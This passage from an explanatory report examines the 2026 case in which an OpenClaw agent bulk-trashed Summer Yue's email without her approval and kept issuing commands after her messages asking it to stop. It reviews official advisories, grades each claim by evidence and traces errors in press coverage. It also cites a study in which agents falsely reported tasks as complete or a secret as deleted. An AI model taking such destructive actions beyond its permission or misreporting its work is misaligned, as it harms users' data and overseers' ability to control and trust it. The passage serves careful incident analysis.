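In early February, China's industry ministry warned about insecure OpenClaw installations but did not ban the program. The official text closest to Yue's case is the 10 March alert from CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, which listed deletion after a misread instruction among the risks. CNCERT called the default security settings "extremely fragile", according to Jiang's *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the agency named emails and core production data as examples of what users could lose.

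No known version of the alert cites Yue, but the officials may well have had her story in mind, since it had been circulating on Chinese news sites for more than a week. They could also have thought of accidental deletion without her example, because it is an obvious risk for any program with this much access. Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, add that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems. The agency attributed the deletion risk to misread instructions, while Yue said an instruction had dropped out of a summary. Phrasing requests more carefully might reduce misreadings, but it would not keep an instruction in the summary.

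On 11 March, China's industry ministry published six dos and six don'ts for using OpenClaw. DoNews summarized them as using official versions, granting minimal permissions, isolating installations and taking care over where software components come from. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association issued longer guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reported that many installations were directly exposed to the internet, which attracted attackers. The guidelines therefore advised ordinary users to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*.

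James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, gave much the same advice in Krebs on Security. The advice is sound against intruders and protects the other files on a computer, but it would not have saved Yue's mail, which was on Google's servers. An agent in a sealed virtual machine can still empty a Gmail account if it has a token that permits deletion. Of all the official advice, only the call for minimal permissions addresses what happened to her.

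The warnings did little to slow adoption in China. The chat app WeChat released an official plug-in for OpenClaw on the same Sunday that CNCERT issued its guidelines. WeChat's owner, Tencent, had become a sponsor of the project a week earlier.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore followed on 28 May with its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). The agency acknowledged "real productivity benefits" alongside serious security risks, and directed readers to a government case study on using the program responsibly.

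### The case later in 2026

*Lost in Context Compaction* made the most direct use of Yue's story, in a test with a mock mailbox. In September, OpenClaw's documentation still listed her phrases "do not do that" and "stop openclaw" among the messages that abort a task.

The episode did no visible harm to OpenClaw's popularity. OpenClaw had 196,000 GitHub stars a week before Yue's post. In a testimonial on OpenClaw's home page, the startup investor Y Combinator says it gained more than 346,000 in under five months. Deletion remained a concern, however. In another testimonial, displayed there in August, Jennifer Marsman praised a Microsoft sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, because it had "prevented deletion of all files on the Desktop".

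Meta was encouraging employees to use an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw, according to Wired reporting cited in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026). ByteDance had done much the same in March with ByteClaw. Both companies were wary of OpenClaw itself and preferred tools they controlled.

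## How much of the accounts has been verified

No outsider is known to have checked Yue's account, though most people who argued about it, whether they ridiculed or defended her, assumed it was accurate. TechCrunch wrote that it could not independently verify what had happened to her inbox, and that she had not replied to its request for comment. Her silence is little reason to doubt her. She answered several strangers on X, so she wasn't avoiding questions, and people at large companies often need permission to talk to a reporter.

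*Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an article on CoClaw, a site with stories and guides about OpenClaw, points out that the public has no session logs, full transcript of the prompts or technical report on the failure from the developers. The public evidence consists of Yue's posts and screenshots. Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on that material, so their coverage doesn't independently confirm her account.

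### The claims one by one

The table below grades each claim by the best evidence for it. "Shown in screenshots" means an image shows the thing itself, such as a command or a timestamped message. If an image only shows Yue or the agent describing what happened, the claim counts as Yue's or the agent's. "Inferred by others" covers conclusions that neither of them stated, and "contradicted" covers claims that conflict with Yue's posts or the screenshots.

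| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yue told the agent to wait for her approval | Stated only by Yue | She quoted the order in a post. The agent agreed later, but she had just repeated the order to it |
| The agent set out to trash mail in bulk | Shown in screenshots | Its commands and comments, including the "nuclear option" |
| It removed hundreds of emails | Stated only by the agent | Its reply after the restart |
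| It removed thousands of emails, or the entire inbox | Contradicted | The agent's own count, and its plan to spare recent mail and the keep list |
| It carried on after her orders to stop | Shown in screenshots | Further commands among her messages |
| Her orders never reached the model | Inferred by others | OpenClaw's stop words and default queue setting in February |
| She ended the run by killing the processes | Stated only by Yue | Her message to the agent |
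| The agent noticed its error and stopped by itself | Contradicted | The same message |
| Compaction removed the order to wait | Stated only by Yue | A follow-up post. Experiments show that this can happen |
| All the mail was lost for good | Contradicted | The agent's reply, which mentions trashing and archiving |
| Some mail was lost for good | Inferred by others | Ahmed's mention of "a few lost emails" |
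| Chris Boyd's agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages | Stated only by Boyd | His account to Bloomberg. No email disappeared |
| The agent Ash wiped its email setup and wrongly reported a secret deleted | Documented by researchers | *Agents of Chaos*. Ash's owner found the email still in the mailbox |

The table omits Civic's report of 2,611 threads, opcldatabase's report of 800 emails and the OECD's entry of 28 March because nobody can trace them to an owner, a log or a reporter who spoke to an owner. It also omits the cases of Boyd and Ash, which are traceable but did not involve an agent removing mail in bulk.

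The best evidence in Yue's case is the screenshots, which show the agent at work and Yue trying to stop it. The instruction she gave beforehand, how she ended the run and how much mail was removed are known only from descriptions.

### What the screenshots can and cannot prove

A screenshot of a chat is easy to fake. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a viral post in which a supposed whistleblower, using a new, anonymous account, accused an unnamed delivery app of fraud and then offered a journalist AI-generated evidence. Yue posted under her own name, from an account that people connected with her job, and would have had much more to lose if caught faking.

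Even if the images aren't forged, Yue could have staged the session, for instance by telling an agent to empty a mailbox she didn't need. Willison describes gray blocks covering the email addresses, so a reader can't tell whether the agent was working in Yue's real inbox, her toy inbox or some other account. She had an obvious privacy reason for hiding the addresses.

Even a genuine, unstaged screenshot of a command does not prove that the command worked. Willison describes commands and comments but none of the results that gog returned. If the agent had omitted gog's `--force` flag, gog would have returned an error, but the command would have looked just as alarming in the chat.

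The claim that the mail was deleted therefore depends on the agent's admission and Yue's account. The admission may be wrong, since agents in the study *Agents of Chaos* reported tasks as complete when they were not. Yue's account is better evidence because she could open the mailbox. She probably posted on the evening of the event, which would have given her about five and a half hours to notice if her mail was still there. However, she described "watching" the agent delete her inbox, and it isn't clear whether she saw messages disappear from Gmail or only saw the commands go by in the chat.

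### Whether the details fit the tools

The details in the screenshots match the software, including the "Exec" labels, the form of the gog search and the plan to keep looping until no old mail was left. A forger who had only read about OpenClaw would probably have gotten something wrong, but one who had it installed could have copied such lines from a real session.

The amount is plausible for the time available. Assuming the agent removed one conversation per second, it would have removed 180 in the three minutes between Yue's first and last messages, and she still had to get to the Mac mini after that. At that speed, several hundred would have taken five or ten minutes, and 3,000 would have taken 50 minutes. But gog's batch commands may be much faster, so a larger number could also fit the timing.

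Yue never sent a plain "stop", which is slight evidence that her account is real, although PC Gamer cited it when raising the possibility that "none of this is real at all". An owner who sent one would very probably have had only a minor annoyance and no reason to run anywhere, so the owners with a story like Yue's are the ones who typed something longer. Somebody who invented the exchange without knowing that a plain "stop" halts OpenClaw might well have included one, because it is the obvious thing to write, and experienced users would have replied that this couldn't have happened.

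Two other details would be odd choices in an invented story because they seem to weaken it. Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her instruction, yet she published a reply from the agent that begins "Yes, I remember", which seems at first to refute her. She also volunteered that she might have missed a "be proactive" line in the standing files, and Windows Central quotes her as saying she hadn't figured that part out yet.

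OpenClaw's developers added her phrases to the stop list within two days, but this does not verify the event either. They could see from their code that a message such as "STOP OPENCLAW" would fail, which was reason enough to fix it whether or not anyone had lost mail.

### What Yue stood to gain or lose

Some readers suspected that she wanted attention. One Slashdot commenter wrote that there is an "incentive to manufacture this kind of story", and another called it "a cynically engineered PR stunt". She did get far more attention than she was used to. According to Ahmed, she usually posted pictures of beach walks with her dog and messages about testing the honesty of AI assistants.

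She had no obvious way to benefit from the attention. In the posts quoted in the press, she was not promoting a product, a paper or a company. Most of the attention was ridicule, which she must have partly expected, since her post began "Nothing humbles you". She gave critics a reason to question her competence in her own field and embarrassed an employer that had reportedly just banned the program from its work machines. Being caught in a hoax would have been even worse for her, because she works on making AI systems trustworthy.

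A Tom's Hardware reader suspected that the story was planted, which would have required Yue's cooperation or control of her account. She continued to answer questions through that account, and neither she nor Meta is known to have disowned the posts.

Yue is more likely to have exaggerated her account than invented it. People often embellish funny stories about their own mistakes slightly, and the phrase "speedrun deleting your inbox" was partly a joke. She may have lost less mail than the phrase suggests, or had a shorter run to the Mac mini. Such exaggeration would not affect the commands or the times of her messages.

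The evidence makes it very probable that Yue's agent removed a lot of mail without her approval and that her messages failed to stop it. The number of emails is less certain because it came from an agent. The cause is also less certain because Yue had doubts about part of it.

### How "your inbox" became "her entire inbox"

Yue wrote that she had watched the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox". That can mean an attempt in progress, but many retellings described a completed deletion. Gizmodo reported that she had posted that OpenClaw deleted her entire inbox, which attributes the exaggeration to Yue herself. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent "started wiping that entire inbox" in its text and that it "wipes the inbox" in its headline. ForkLog reported in *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* that the agent deleted "everything indiscriminately", although the agent's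 plan had excluded recent mail and a keep list.

By early March, an exaggerated version had reached the main stage of Mobile World Congress, where Kate Crawford called Yue "the head of safety for Meta" and said that the agent had "deleted her entire inbox". This overstated both Yue's job and her loss, but Crawford's question about how to test agents before delegating to them doesn't depend on either exaggeration.

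IBTimes UK both overstated and understated the damage in one article. It referred to "thousands of messages", but also reported that the exercise "nearly" erased her correspondence and called the event a near-miss in a heading. If the agent's account is right, hundreds of emails did leave the inbox.

Descriptions of the toy inbox also differ. Ahmed called it a small "toy" email list, while AIChief's *Openclaw Alert* called it "simulated". The difference affects how cautious she appears, because a trial on real but unimportant mail is a better test than a simulation, even if the inbox was still too small.

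Some of the direct quotations are also inexact. Ahmed gives "Check with me" as the wording of her guardrail prompts, but the order she quoted was "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star changed "Rookie mistake tbh" to "Rookie mistake, to be honest", which is harmless, but a search for the newspaper's wording will miss her post.

### Details that came from nowhere

Other errors cannot be misreadings of Yue's posts, because nothing in the posts resembles them. The clearest example is a ClawdBytes article in which Meta's safety director gives OpenClaw agents access to her corporate Outlook mailbox. The article describes a configuration file, a connection through Microsoft's API and an internal project called "Project Clawmail", and it reports a statement from Meta that its AI Ethics board had approved the pilot.

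ClawdBytes credits the story to Windows Central, but the Windows Central article doesn't mention an Outlook mailbox, any such project or a statement from Meta. Windows Central's headline begins "Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails", and the first sentence on ClawdBytes is nearly the same, with "corporate" added. Windows Central mentions the deletion only in the second half of its headline, and ClawdBytes doesn't mention it at all. Most likely, a language model received part of the headline from a news feed and made up the rest of the story.

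The ClawdBytes article reporting that she lost her entire *personal* inbox has the same weakness. It says that attempts to reach an OpenClaw spokesperson "went unanswered", but its next sentence reports an emailed reply from a company representative. OpenClaw was an open-source project, not a company with a press office. Both articles give the date 24 February, but they disagree about whose mailbox it was, so at least one is wrong.

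BitcoinWorld's *OpenClaw AI Agent Nightmare* (2026), published on 24 February and republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, follows the real events more closely. However, it calls Yue "Summer Yu" and dates the incident to late 2024, about a year before OpenClaw existed. It also claims the agent continued until it was "physically disconnected from the host computer", whereas Yue killed processes on the host, which does not require unplugging anything.

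BitcoinWorld's explanation of the failed stop messages is a more misleading error. It suggests that the messages were lost or garbled because they arrived while the agent was compacting its context. Yue blamed compaction only for the loss of her earlier order. She sent the three stop messages over about two minutes, while the agent was issuing commands, so compaction is a poor explanation for all three. OpenClaw's stop words and message queue explain the failures much better. A reader who believed BitcoinWorld would conclude that no message could have stopped the agent, when the single word "stop" probably would have.

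CoClaw is harder to dismiss because it separates Yue's explanation from established fact and lists nine sources. But it dates her post to 20 February and cites Willison, whose entry is dated the 23rd. It says she had encouraged the agent to be proactive, while she wrote that she had deleted every such instruction she could find. It also says she told the agent to keep mail older than two weeks, but no quoted post contains that instruction, and old mail was what the agent set out to remove.

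If CoClaw were right about the encouragement to be proactive, Yue would bear more of the blame and compaction would be a weaker explanation. Such an error can change a reader's view of the cause, even in an article that warns against claiming too much.

### Which chat app she used

Sources also differ over which chat app she used. Landymore and AIChief, which paraphrases an item from The Verge, both name WhatsApp without qualification, while Willison was less sure. A Slashdot commenter assumed she had used "a Chat app, like WhatsApp or Telegram".

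WhatsApp is the best guess for the app Yue used, but the choice of app makes little difference to what happened because OpenClaw's stop words did not depend on it. OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026 does describe one peculiarity of Telegram, where the agent receives messages sent in quick succession as a single turn after a wait that stop commands bypass. But the wait for ordinary short messages is only 300 milliseconds, and Yue's messages were about a minute apart.

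### Ratings and database entries

Some pages present the case as verified without having verified it. LatestLY rated its own article five out of five for trustworthiness and called the information "thoroughly cross-checked and confirmed". The only source it names for this is Yue's X account, which is evidence that she made the claim but doesn't establish that it is true.

Entry 1542 in the AI Incident Database uses cautious wording for the case. In it, the agent "reportedly" tried to delete Yue's emails, and the parties involved are labeled as "alleged". An editor created the entry on 18 June 2026, almost four months after the event. It is based on one press report, a Business Insider article whose headline describes the director as sharing "her OpenClaw email-deletion nightmare".

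The database entry does not add a second witness, because it summarizes a Business Insider article that retold what Yue had shared. Despite the four-month delay, the entry contains no new evidence, such as a log or a statement about recovered mail. It lists "OpenClaw users" and "Email account holders" among those harmed, but these are broad categories that include Yue, so they are not evidence of further victims.

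Readers can submit a "variant" to the database, meaning an incident with the same causes, harms and AI system as an existing entry, even if no news outlet has covered it. Entry 1542 lists no variants, but this is only weak evidence that no similar incidents occurred, since few people who lose email this way will have heard of the database.

The OECD entry is worded less cautiously. Its summary states as fact that the agent "ignored her commands and deleted hundreds of her emails", and its classification calls the harm "realized". The page labels both texts as AI-generated and says they do not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries. The summary is based on news reports, so it does not independently confirm the deletion.

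The monitor's automatic classification also fits the case badly. It lists workers and business as the affected parties and IT infrastructure as the industry, presumably because Yue works for a technology company, but the mailbox was apparently her own. Anyone using the monitor to count harm to businesses could include her inbox by mistake.

The two databases differ on whether the agent succeeded in deleting mail. The OECD version is closer to the agent's own admission, though it leaves out the archiving. Neither database cites an examination of the mailbox, which could have shown which account is correct.
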